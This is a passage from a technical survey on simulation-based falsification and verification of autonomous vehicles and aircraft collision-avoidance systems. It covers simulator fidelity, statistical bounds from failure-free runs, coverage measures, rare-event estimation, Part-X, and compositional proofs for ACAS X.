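The same analysis applies to the cut-in at 6 m, where removing either the cut-in or the perception delay prevents the collision. Each alone is therefore a necessary explanation, but only the two together are a sufficient explanation, as we would expect of an interaction failure.

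A scene with 19 obstacles has 524,288 possible subsets, so testing them all is impractical. Yaacov and colleagues' program tries 50 random removals and ranks each obstacle by the size of the smallest removal that included it and changed the outcome. It then removes obstacles in that order until the outcome changes, and looks for a smaller set that also changes it. On average, this took fewer simulations than testing subsets from the smallest upwards, but the reduction varied widely. On one track with 18 obstacles, the number of simulations fell from 301 to 76, while on another with 19 it fell only from 340 to 324.

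The method treats the crash as prevented if the car no longer hits the same obstacle, so the changed scene may contain a different crash. It also explains the failure in terms of the scene, so to find the responsible part of the software, engineers still have to rerun the failure with individual components replaced or switched off, as the SafeDrive team did.

### Trying another simulator

A failure may also be an artifact of the simulator, so one check is to replay it in a different one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three simulators and counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. This filter is useful, but it can accept a false failure if all three simulators share the same unrealistic simplification. It can also reject a real failure that occurs in only one simulator because the other two leave out the effect that causes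 it.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simplified and detailed simulators on 592 scenarios, using two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. With Autoware Mini, for example, the detailed simulator generated sensor data and modelled the car's physics, while the simplified one gave the software the true positions of obstacles and used a much simpler model of the car's motion. Tests in the simplified simulators ran between 1.8 and 4 times as fast.

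The two kinds of simulator agreed on whether a scenario was a failure in 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. (Sorokin and colleagues give the higher figure for Autoware Mini, but their precision and recall figures imply that it belongs to FrenetiX.) Nearly all the agreement was on safe runs. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten. Only 6.5% to 25.4% of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other, depending on the driving system and the direction of the comparison. If the two simulators' results had been unrelated, with the same failure rates, they would still have agreed about 78% and 67% of the time, respectively. The simpler simulator's results therefore provided almost no information about the detailed simulator's.

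Searching in a simple simulator and then replaying the failures in a detailed one is risky because the failures may not recur. In a cut-in scenario, searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failures that recurred in the detailed one. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in about half as many tests.

SimFusion instead chooses between a simpler simulator and a detailed one for each test. It trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree, and uses the simpler one only when agreement seems likely. Over three scenarios, it found an average of 156 confirmed failures per search, compared with 74 for the detailed simulator alone. The classifier itself isn't very impressive. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 0.75 and 0.87, but always predicting agreement would score 0.77 or 0.88 at the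 two overall agreement rates. Better evidence that the classifier helps is that SimFusion found 17% to 22% more failures than choosing a simulator at random. SimFusion still missed some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the simpler simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% failed with FrenetiX.

### Testing the failure on a track

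Even a detailed simulator needs to be checked against reality. UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping regulation discussed earlier, lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that the tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. Good agreement on pedestrian crossings would therefore not be enough to justify using simulated cut-ins as evidence.

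Fremont, Kim and colleagues made such a comparison in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a real car running Baidu's Apollo software. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian hesitated in the road, and their centres had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The car violated this requirement in about 2% of 1,294 simulated tests. They chose seven of the simulated tests to repeat on a track with a pedestrian dummy.

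| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Narrowly safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was clearly useful for choosing track tests, but eight runs are too few to estimate precisely how often simulated failures also occur on the track. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 24% to 91%. Fremont and colleagues also left out a group of simulated failures that the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce.

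Individual runs varied widely. In one of the narrowly safe tests, the smallest distance was 4.8 m in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m on the track. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To reduce that effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again with the dummy's actual timing. The largest deviations between the real and simulated paths were still on the order of 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repetitions of the same simulation. They conclude that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

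They also used the recorded data to look for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In four, the software alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Runs of the same test could fail for different reasons, so a failure on the track confirms that a situation is dangerous, but not that the simulation failed for the same reason.

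The tests took about eight people a full day, half of it for setup, so few failures can be checked this way. The truck's collisions have not been tested like this, and Warner and colleagues leave the comparison with reality to future work. It would be sensible to start with the five collisions that passed their deceleration test.

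## What a search that finds nothing shows

A search that ends without a counterexample has four possible explanations:

- The system meets the requirement in every situation that the search could produce.
- A failure exists, but the search needed more simulations to reach it.
- A failure exists, but the scores led the search away from it, so more simulations of the same kind may not help.
- The system fails only in situations that the simulator or its settings rule out.

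The results can look the same in all four cases. Lee and colleagues, for example, couldn't tell whether the 82 aircraft encounters in which AST found no near collision were safe or whether AST had missed one.

If the lowest robustness found was still falling when the search stopped, for example from 12 after 500 simulations to 6 after 1,000 and 3 after 1,500, the budget was probably too small. If it hasn't changed for the last 1,000 simulations, the search has either found the true minimum or got stuck. Restarting from different points helps tell which. If ten restarts all end at the same input with the same positive robustness, that is some evidence of a true minimum, while ten different end points suggest that the search gets stuck easily.

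A more direct check is to plant a failure. Engineers can weaken the simulated brakes, add a delay or tighten the requirement until they know a violation exists, then run the same search with the same budget. If the search misses the planted failure, finding no failures in the real system is little evidence that there are none. Finding the planted failure is weaker evidence about the search, since it may be easier to find than a real one.

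### What failure-free random runs establish

Random sampling is often a poor way to find rare failures, but it has the advantage that an empty result has a clear statistical meaning. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

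After 2,000 failure-free runs, such as the random tests of the commercial truck, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per run is 0.15%. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires about 3 million failure-free runs, which take about 35 days at one second each.

The bound applies to a single run, so its practical meaning depends on what a run represents. If a run is one cut-in and a truck meets ten cut-ins a day, a probability of 0.15% would mean a collision about every 67 days.

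Wang and colleagues measured how rare failures can be in a simulated intersection where a self-driving car with noisy sensors meets one other car. Their random simulations took three weeks on a computer cluster. When the other car came from the south, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 per million. When it came from the north, 2.5 million runs produced 1,892, or 757 per million. A test of 2,000 runs would find no collision 99.7% of the time for cars from the south and 22% of the time for cars from the north. (The researchers chose the noise level to get a reasonable number of failures, so these rates don't describe real cars.)

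These results also show how an average can hide risk. If cars came equally often from all four directions, the overall rate would be about 218 per million, and a bound on that rate wouldn't show that one direction was 500 times as dangerous as another. Where the risk in a particular situation matters, that situation needs its own runs and bound.

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the runs are independent draws from the stated disturbance model and all test the same version of the system. If engineers fix a bug, the count of runs starts again. Every failure must also be included. With one failure in *n* runs, the 95% bound is about 4.7/*n*, so an engineer who dismisses that failure as a glitch and reports 3/*n* understates the bound by more than a third. If the runs are drawn uniformly from the allowed ranges, as in the falsification competition, the rule bounds the share of those ranges that fails,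 which may be very different from how often the system fails in use.

### Why an adaptive search earns no such bound

An adaptive search chooses each run using earlier scores, so its runs are not independent draws from the disturbance model, and the 3/*n* rule can be badly wrong. ForeSee's ten unsuccessful searches on CC2, one of the chasing-cars requirements, used 15,000 simulations in total, for which the rule would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the share of inputs that fail. But random sampling found violations after 12.4 simulations on average, which suggests that the share is about 8%, or 400 times the bound.

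If an adaptive search reliably finds planted failures, then finding nothing is still a good reason to think that similar failures are absent, although there is no formula for how strong a reason it is. Engineers who also want a bound on the failure rate can reserve part of the budget for random runs and apply the rule of three to those alone. With 1,000 adaptive and 500 random runs, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, if the random runs find no failures.

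Rewarding a search for visiting new parts of the input space also makes it less likely to miss a failure. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017) combine such a reward with robustness in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*. Their program divides the space into regions with high and low scores, samples the unexplored and low-scoring ones more often, and starts local searches from the best points. On a difficult powertrain requirement, it found a violation with every random seed they tried, while neither random sampling nor CMA-ES alone found one.

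### Coverage measures

Testing everything is rarely possible. Ten inputs with ten values each give 10<sup>10</sup> combinations, which would take about 317 years to test at one second each. Even then, a failure could lie between the chosen values. Engineers therefore use coverage measures, which summarise how thoroughly a set of tests has explored the possibilities.

| Measure | What it computes | What it leaves out |
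|---|---|---|
| Grid-cell count | how many cells of a grid contain a test | differences within a cell |
| Dispersion | the size of the largest gap between tests | how likely or dangerous the conditions in the gap are |
| Star discrepancy | how unevenly the tests are spread | failure regions smaller than the gaps |
| Pairwise coverage | the share of all pairs of input values that occur in some test | failures that need three or more particular values |

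Star discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of tests inside a box and the box's share of the search space's volume, taken over every box that starts at one fixed corner of the space. If a single input ranges from 0 to 1 and all the tests lie below 0.5, the box from 0 to 0.5 contains all the tests but only half the volume, so the discrepancy is at least 0.5. A falsification engine that works well concentrates its tests where scores are low, so its tests will usually have a high discrepancy.

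Dispersion can sometimes help prove that a range contains no failures. In the cut-in example, suppose the second car holds its speed of 12 m/s. The smallest distance between the cars is then the initial gap minus 8 m, so it changes by one metre for each metre of gap. An engineer tests every whole-metre gap from 10 m to 40 m, and the smallest distance in any run is 2 m. Every untested gap in this range is within half a metre of a tested one, so its smallest distance is at least 1.5 m. These 31 runs therefore rule out a collision for every gap in the range.

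The argument depends on a limit on how fast the score can change, which engineers rarely know for a black box. It also becomes impractical as inputs are added. With ten inputs, 2,000 tests are only about as dense as a grid with 2.1 values per input, because the tenth root of 2,000 is about 2.1.

Pairwise coverage needs far fewer tests. Ten inputs with ten values each have 4,500 pairs of values, and 121 well-chosen runs can include them all. These runs would find a failure that occurs whenever the gap is short and the other car brakes hard. But they may miss a failure that requires six inputs to be near their limits at once, as AT1 roughly does.

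The scale of a coverage measure can also mislead. Adimoolam and colleagues propose cell occupancy, the logarithm of the number of occupied cells divided by the logarithm of the total number of cells. If tests occupy 2,000 of 10 billion cells, cell occupancy is 3.3/10 = 0.33, which a reader could easily mistake for 33%, although the tests occupy only 0.00002% of the cells. The logarithm keeps the number in a convenient range, so the measure is useful for comparing two sets of tests, but not for judging whether either is sufficient.

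These calculations use the inputs. Engineers can also measure coverage of the system's states, such as combinations of speed and gear. State coverage is more relevant because many different inputs can lead to the same state. Adimoolam and colleagues object that the state of a large industrial model may be hard to observe and that some states may be unreachable, so a program can waste simulations trying to reach them. Code coverage also has limits, as the SafeDrive searches showed.

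### Estimating a small probability with importance sampling

When failures are rare, importance sampling can estimate their probability with far fewer runs by making them more common in simulation and then correcting for this. It draws disturbances from a proposal distribution *q* instead of the disturbance model *p*, and weights each failing run **x** by *p*(**x**)/*q*(**x**). The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

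One such proposal is the tilted distribution for the four sensor errors, which raises the mean of each error to 1.5. A thousand runs drawn from it estimate the true failure probability of 0.135% with a relative standard error of about 6%. Plain random sampling would need about 218,000 runs to be as precise.

Suppose the system also fails if the errors add up to −6 or less, as a vehicle might leave its lane on either side. The true probability doubles to 0.27%. Under the proposal, the sum has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so −6 is six standard deviations below the mean, and a total that low has a probability of about one in a billion. A thousand runs will almost certainly include none of these failures. The estimate will stay near 0.135%, and its calculated standard error will still be 6%, because the program calculates it only from the failures in those runs.

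The estimate can be wrong by much more than a factor of two. If the system fails on the negative side at −4 instead of −6, the true probability is 2.4%, but the thousand runs will almost certainly still miss that side, making the estimate 18 times too low. Even 200 ordinary random runs would help here, since they have a 99% chance of including a failure on the negative side.

Another precaution is to mix the two distributions, drawing perhaps 10% of the runs from the original disturbance model. No run can then have a weight above 10, whereas under the shifted proposal alone a run with a total of −6 would have a weight of about 730,000. The mixture may still miss the missing region. With the limit at −6, the 100 runs drawn from the original model in a sample of 1,000 would include such a failure only about 13% of the time.

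### Adaptive splitting

Adaptive splitting approaches rare failures in stages and needs no proposal distribution. A typical version works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them and keep the 100 with the lowest robustness. The highest robustness among these 100 becomes a threshold.
2. Copy the survivors and alter the copies slightly until there are 1,000 sequences again. Reject any change that takes a run back above the threshold, and accept the others at rates that keep the sequences distributed according to the disturbance model.
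3. Repeat with a lower threshold until at least a tenth of the runs fail.
4. Multiply the fractions that survived each stage by the fraction that fails at the end.

Robustness is 6 minus the sum of the four errors. About 10% of ordinary runs have a sum of at least 2.56, 10% of those reach 4.65, and 13.5% of those reach 6. The estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.00135, using about 2,800 runs. A one-in-a-million failure would need six stages and about 5,500 runs, or more if the altered copies stay too similar.

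Splitting assumes that runs with low robustness are on the way to failure. If a second kind of failure arises among inputs whose robustness stays high until they suddenly fail, the program discards those inputs in the first stage. All later sequences descend from the survivors, so the program may never return to that region. In Lidén Eddeland and colleagues' small test system, robustness rises as the inputs approach the failure, so splitting would move away from it, as falsification did.

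Counterexamples from other searches are a useful check on both methods. If a falsification engine has found a failure and the estimator has generated none near it, the estimate is missing at least one failure region. This check isn't available when no search has found a failure.

### How Part-X works

Part-X tries to provide a falsification search and a statement about the untested inputs at the same time. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, start with a box that contains all allowed inputs and proceed as follows:

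1. Simulate some well-spread inputs in the box, then add more where Bayesian optimisation expects low robustness.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. For every untested input, this predicts a robustness and an uncertainty.
3. Classify the box as satisfying if even the pessimistic prediction is above zero everywhere in it, and as violating if even the optimistic prediction is below zero everywhere. The program checks this at randomly chosen inputs.
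4. If neither holds, cut the box into equal parts along a randomly chosen input and repeat the process in each part.
5. Continue to sample the classified boxes occasionally, and reopen any whose classification no longer fits the data.

Suppose the lowest prediction in a box is 20 with a standard deviation of 5. The pessimistic value is 20 − 1.96 × 5 ≈ 10, so the program classifies the box as satisfying. If the lowest prediction were 4 instead, the pessimistic value would be about −6 and the program would cut the box.

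Part-X fits a separate model in each box, so it can handle a score that jumps, for example at a gear change, provided that the cuts eventually separate the two sides of the jump. At the end, it estimates the falsification volume, which is the share of the input space where it predicts failures. This equals the probability of failure only if all inputs are equally likely. Pedrielli and colleagues also describe it as the probability that a failing input exists, but that is a different quantity. If one input in a million fails, the falsification volume is one millionth, while the probability that a failing input exists is 1.

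Part-X was tested on the F-16 controller with three starting angles as inputs. Raising the starting altitude made the task harder. At each altitude, 50 searches of up to 5,000 simulations each were compared with 250,000 random simulations, also divided into 50 sets. The table gives volumes in failing inputs per million.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X searches that found a failure | Random sets with a failure | Estimated volume | Upper limit | Lowest altitude Part-X reached (feet) |
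|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 702 | −38.5 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 12 | −0.4 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 9.3 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none given | 61.7 |

At 2,338.4 feet, 46 of the 50 searches found no failure although one existed, so an engineer who ran only one search would probably have missed it. The estimated volume is more informative than the search result alone because it stayed above zero.

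The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 12 per million for the 250,000 failure-free random runs at 2,338.4 feet. That is not much higher than Part-X's 9.3, and it requires no assumption about how the score varies. At 2,350 feet, Part-X's limit is about 250 times lower than the limit from random runs. The improvement comes from the model's assumption that robustness varies smoothly within each box. That assumption seems reasonable here because the lowest altitude rose by almost exactly one foot for every foot added to the starting altitude.

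Pedrielli and colleagues calculate the limits from the 50 repeated searches, and the published numbers match the average estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the individual estimates. The limits therefore show how much the estimate varies between repeats, not how far it may be from the true value. If all the repeats make the same mistake, the interval will be narrow but will miss the true value.

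### Part-X in the 2026 competition

Khandait and colleagues publish Part-X's intervals for the competition benchmarks but don't analyse them in depth. Each interval comes from ten trials of up to 2,000 simulations each. AT51 and AT52 require the transmission to stay in first or second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. CCx requires every pair of neighbouring chasing cars to stay more than 7.5 apart.

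| Requirement | Signal format | Part-X trials with a failure | 95% interval for the volume | Results of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT51 | free | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | ForeSee succeeded in 10 trials, ATheNA in 5, random sampling in 1 |
| AT51 | fixed | 10 of 10 | 22% to 59% | random sampling needed 20.5 simulations |
| AT52 | fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | random sampling needed 74.1 simulations |
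| CCx | fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | random sampling succeeded in 6 trials |
| F16 | not applicable | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | four methods succeeded in 10 trials each |

The interval in the first row could be correct for smooth pedal movements but not apply to abrupt ones, which would reconcile it with the other methods' confirmed counterexamples to AT51. In the free format, each team chooses its own signals. Part-X used smooth curves, while ForeSee held the pedals constant and changed them in jumps. ConBO-LS, which uses the same kind of curves as Part-X, also found no violation.

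Even for smooth curves, an interval of exactly zero is too narrow. Part-X used at most 20,000 simulations over its ten trials. If they had all been random, the 3/*n* bound would be 0.015%. Random sampling found one violation in about 14,400 simulations, a rate of roughly 0.007%. If the random sampling used signals similar to Part-X's, a violating share of that size would be small enough for Part-X to miss, but the volume would not be zero.

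The F16 row is harder to interpret. The validator doesn't support this model, so nobody has independently confirmed the four methods' counterexamples. Part-X's numbers are also old. They already appeared in *ARCH-COMP 2022* (Ernst and colleagues, 2022), where the only other entry for F16 found no failure either. The model or its settings may have changed since then. Even a small change could explain the different results, since in the earlier experiments a system that failed in every search differed from one that failed in none by only 50 feet of starting altitude. The row is a reason to rerun Part-X on the current model, but it doesn't prove that the method was wrong.

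The rows for AT52 and CCx are better evidence against the intervals, because Part-X found violations in all ten trials and still reported a volume of zero. The violations aren't just isolated points. Random testing needed an average of 74.1 simulations to find a violation of AT52, which suggests that about 1.3% of inputs violate it. On AT51 in the fixed format, the reported volume seems to be too high instead. If at least 22% of inputs failed, random testing would need 4.5 simulations or fewer on average to find a failure. Part-X needed 13.3, although it began each trial with 20 well-spread inputs.

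One possible cause of the zeros is how a Gaussian process estimates uncertainty. Requirements on gears often produce scores that change in steps. If all the tested inputs in a box have the same score, the estimated variance is zero. The model then predicts that score everywhere in the box with no uncertainty, and Part-X classifies the box as satisfying. If this happens in all ten trials, every estimate and the width of the interval are zero. Where Part-X did find a violation, the model may have predicted failures only in a tiny area around it, which a check at random points could miss.

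Pedrielli and colleagues' theorems don't rule out such errors. They assume that the score is smooth within regions, that the Gaussian process's parameters are known, and that the initial model passes cross-validation, a test of how well it predicts points left out of the fit. In practice, the program estimates the parameters from the same few runs, and a sample of identical scores passes cross-validation easily.

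The guarantees are also weak for small samples. For a box with *n* tests, the theorems use an error term of at least

(ln(1/α) + 2 ln *n* + 1)/*n*,

where α is the chosen significance level. With 40 tests and α = 0.05, this is 0.28, so the probability that the theorems guarantee for one box is at most 72%. For ten such boxes they multiply these probabilities, which leaves less than 4%. In ten dimensions, cutting every input's range in half just once makes 1,024 boxes, and giving each of them 20 tests would take over 20,000 simulations, ten times the competition budget.

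The safest approach is therefore to use Part-X's map of suspicious regions to decide where to test next, and separate random runs to get a bound. In the journal version of *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues (2023) suggest that practitioners add tests until they reach the confidence they want. This is sensible only if the model's assumptions hold, since practitioners who got an interval of zero to zero would stop testing. The paper leaves systems that behave randomly to future work.

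### Hazards the simulator can't produce

A search cannot find a failure that its simulator cannot represent. If the simulator gives the driving software the true position of every obstacle, the software can't fail to detect a pedestrian. If the other car always holds its speed, no run can include that car braking suddenly. Running more simulations or using a better search algorithm doesn't remove these limits.

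The effect on a safety claim can be large. Let *u* be the share of real situations that lie outside the simulator's range, and *p* the probability of failure in the situations it can represent. Without any information about the outside situations, the overall probability of failure could be as high as

(1 − *u*)*p* + *u*.

If 1% of real cut-ins involve behaviour the simulator leaves out, the overall probability of failure could be as high as 1% even if *p* is zero. Running 3 million simulations to push the bound on *p* below one in a million would then be mostly wasted effort.

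Engineers can estimate *u* by comparing the simulator's settings with recorded events. If 300 randomly selected real cut-ins all fall within the allowed ranges, the 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the share of cut-ins outside them. The recordings have to come from the roads and weather in which the car will operate, and they have to include the relevant quantity. A log of only the other car's position at five-second intervals may not show how abruptly it braked.

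Engineers can also use the simulator to try to reproduce past accidents and hazards listed by experts. Any hazard they can't reproduce is outside the simulator's range. For the truck, the hazards to test would include the missed vehicles and late measurements. This can reveal gaps in the simulator but can't show that none remain, because the experts may have overlooked the same hazard as the people who built it.

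It also helps to rerun a sample of passed tests in a more detailed simulator, as Sorokin and colleagues did, because rechecking only the failures never reveals a test that wrongly passed.

### Reporting an empty result

A report of a search that found nothing should contain enough information for a reader to judge all four explanations:

- the exact requirement, and the versions of the system and the simulator
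- everything the search could vary, including ranges, control points, the shape of signals and starting conditions, and the default behaviour of everything else
- the search engines and their settings, the number of simulations and every repeat, including abandoned ones
- the lowest robustness, when the search reached it, and whether the input was at the edge of a range
- the planted failures that the search found and missed
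- the number of independent random runs, the distribution they came from, any failures among them, and the resulting bound
- known hazards that the simulator can't represent, and any other tests that address them.

The settings matter even when the search seems thorough, as the effect of the learning rate in the truck study showed.

In the cut-in example, suppose an engineer makes 2,000 independent runs with gaps drawn from a stated distribution between 10 and 40 m, and none ends in a collision. The engineer can report with 95% confidence that the probability of a collision is below 0.15% for cut-ins with gaps drawn from that distribution. If the other car always held its speed, the report must say so, because the result doesn't cover drivers who cut in and then brake.

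## Comparing and combining search with compositional proof

A compositional proof covers all and only the conditions that satisfy its assumptions. Engineers who know exactly what those assumptions are can aim a search at conditions that violate them.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest rule for combining two contracts. They write ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ for the claim that any system which contains the component *M* and satisfies the assumption *A* also has the property *P*. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

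- ⟨*A*, *M*<sub>1</sub>, *P*⟩: the first component ensures *P* as long as *A* holds.
- ⟨true, *M*<sub>2</sub>, *A*⟩: the second component ensures *A*, whatever surrounds it.
- Therefore ⟨true, *M*<sub>1</sub> ∥ *M*<sub>2</sub>, *P*⟩: the two components running together ensure *P*.

In the braking example, *M*<sub>1</sub> is the brakes and the car's motion, *M*<sub>2</sub> is the perception software, *P* is "the car stops within 35 m", and *A* is "the report arrives within 0.5 seconds". The first premise can be proved with simple arithmetic. The second is much harder to prove because it must hold for every image the camera might produce.

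We can also calculate backwards from the property to the weakest assumption that ensures it. To stop within *d* metres, the car needs the report within (*d* − 25)/20 seconds, which is 0.5 seconds for 35 m and 1 second for 45 m. Perception software is good enough if and only if it meets this limit.

Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this backward step and applied it to TaxiNet, a neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway by using camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The simplest version of their model has three positions and three headings, which gives nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is far to the right and pointing further right, it has to turn left, and the controller turns it left for only three of the nine estimates. If it is far to the right but pointing straight ahead, it only has to avoid turning right,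 so six of the nine are acceptable. The network can therefore be wrong in many ways without endangering the aircraft.

This establishes the first premise, but Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the second infeasible to prove, because the network is complex and the camera and its surroundings are hard to model. They propose monitoring the network's estimates during operation instead. A monitor helps only if the aircraft can respond safely when the assumption fails, for example by stopping. It would also raise the alarm fairly often. In their probabilistic model, the chance of at least one violation approached 100% on long runs, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

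The rule avoids circular reasoning because *M*<sub>2</sub> needs no assumption of its own. Components in a closed loop often rely on each other, so mistakes are easier to make. For example, if two components feed each other and each guarantees an output of 0 whenever its input is 0, their contracts still allow both outputs to be 1. Both outputs will stay at 0 if both components start at 0 and each responds only to the other's previous output, since neither can be the first to change.

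### How a system can fail although its component proofs are correct

| What is wrong | Example | A whole-system search can find it if | The search misses it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assumption is false in operation | a car cuts in closer than 35 m | the search can set the gap | every simulated gap is at least 35 m |
| Nobody stated the system property | four cars at a crossroads wait for each other forever | someone adds a requirement that cars get through | the only requirement is to avoid collisions |
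| The property doesn't follow from the contracts | three aircraft agree in pairs but climb together | the simulator contains three aircraft | it contains only two |
| The deployed code differs from the verified model | the code rounds a number that the model treats as exact | the search runs the deployed code | it runs the model from the proof |

The second row is the hardest for a search, because a search can only look for violations of written requirements. If the only requirement is to avoid collisions, four stationary cars meet it and receive a good robustness score. Somebody watching a replay might notice the problem, but engineers rarely replay runs that pass.

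The last column matters in practice because the same people often write the contracts and configure the simulator. An engineer who believes that nothing will enter the lane closer than 35 m has little reason to include 6 m in the search range. A good precaution is to configure the search from the proof's list of assumptions, extending the ranges until it can break each one in turn. If the system still meets its requirement when an assumption is false, the assumption may be stronger than necessary. If the system fails, the engineer needs evidence that the assumption holds in real operation.

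Some assumptions are part of the method itself. In *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make STL requirements decidable by assuming that signals stay constant between regular clock ticks. They use this to check timing properties of a human heart model, with one-millisecond ticks. A simulator that records signals only at those ticks would share this assumption, so a search using it couldn't find a violation that begins and ends between two ticks.

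### What the ACAS X proofs established

The theorem-proving work on ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues tested with AST, shows how much a proof can contribute. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked in three steps:

1. For each advisory, they derived a safe region. This is a set of relative positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows the advisory can't have a near mid-air collision.
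2. With the theorem prover KeYmaera, they proved that no near collision occurs as long as ACAS X issues every advisory inside its safe region.
3. They checked whether the advisories in the table at the core of ACAS X obey this condition.

The theorem covers every way the pilot might comply, including climbing faster than the advisory requires. But it assumes that ACAS X has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft, the intruder, keeps a constant vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot starts complying within a set delay and accelerates at or above a set rate, usually a quarter of *g*.

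The table contains about 649 billion states. With a three-second delay, its advisory failed the condition in 15.2 billion of them (2.3%), although another advisory would have passed. Jeannin and colleagues call these states counterexamples, but "mismatches" is a better name here because they are weaker than the counterexamples found by falsification. In a mismatch, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the advisory is safe to follow forever, but ACAS X may correct it a few seconds later. The other 97.7% aren't all safe, because they include states in which no advisory passes.

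The percentage also depends on which states we count. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the study and limited this check to the roughly 196 billion states where no earlier advisory is in force. They found about 15 billion mismatches, or nearly 8%. Neither percentage is a probability, since the table's states are spaced more closely where aircraft are close together.

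In one mismatch from the 2015 study, the aircraft with ACAS X, called the ownship, is climbing at 50 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away horizontally, descending at 50 feet per second, and the horizontal distance shrinks by 180 feet per second. If both aircraft hold these rates, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. When they pass each other after 22 seconds, the ownship is about 1,000 feet above the intruder.

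The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at a quarter of *g*, the ownship stops climbing after about six seconds, 155 feet above its starting altitude. The intruder has descended to 89 feet above that starting altitude when the aircraft pass, so they are only 66 feet apart. ACAS X could still prevent the near collision with a later advisory, but the first one created the danger. Jeannin and colleagues traced the behaviour mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving them.

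Simulation can find such flaws too. The 2016 study describes a similar encounter in which a "do not climb" advisory leads to a near collision, and the ACAS X team had independently discovered that behaviour through simulation. But the exhaustive comparison was more thorough, because it checked every state in the table against every permitted pilot response. It took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

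The comparison didn't cover the states between the table's entries, where ACAS X interpolates the scores of the possible advisories. Suppose "climb" scores 10 in one state and 0 in the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 in both. Halfway between the two states, "climb" and "descend" each score 5, so ACAS X advises "level off", which isn't the best choice in either state. A check of only those two states would therefore never examine the advisory that the pilot receives between them.

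The proof also leaves out the corrections that ACAS X applies during flight, intruders that carry a collision avoidance system, and encounters with several intruders. The near collisions that AST found all involved aircraft that carried ACAS X and responded to it, so the theorem doesn't cover them and they don't contradict it.

Later proofs relaxed some of these assumptions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat an encounter as a game between two pilots, so the intruder may manoeuvre. They still have to limit how sharply it manoeuvres, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. They prove that the ownship always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whereas the earlier theorem covers every manoeuvre that complies with the advisory.

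Such proofs take a lot of work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and gives a method for automatically deriving explicit formulas for the safe regions.

### Exhaustive analysis of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it issues advisories to turn. Its table was so large that researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks, which then became a popular test for verification methods. Most proofs concerned a single decision by a network, such as whether it commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Such a property is like a component's contract. Proving it doesn't show that the aircraft avoid each other, because that also depends on how they move and what the networks command next.

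Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to check. They then worked backwards from the near collisions:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
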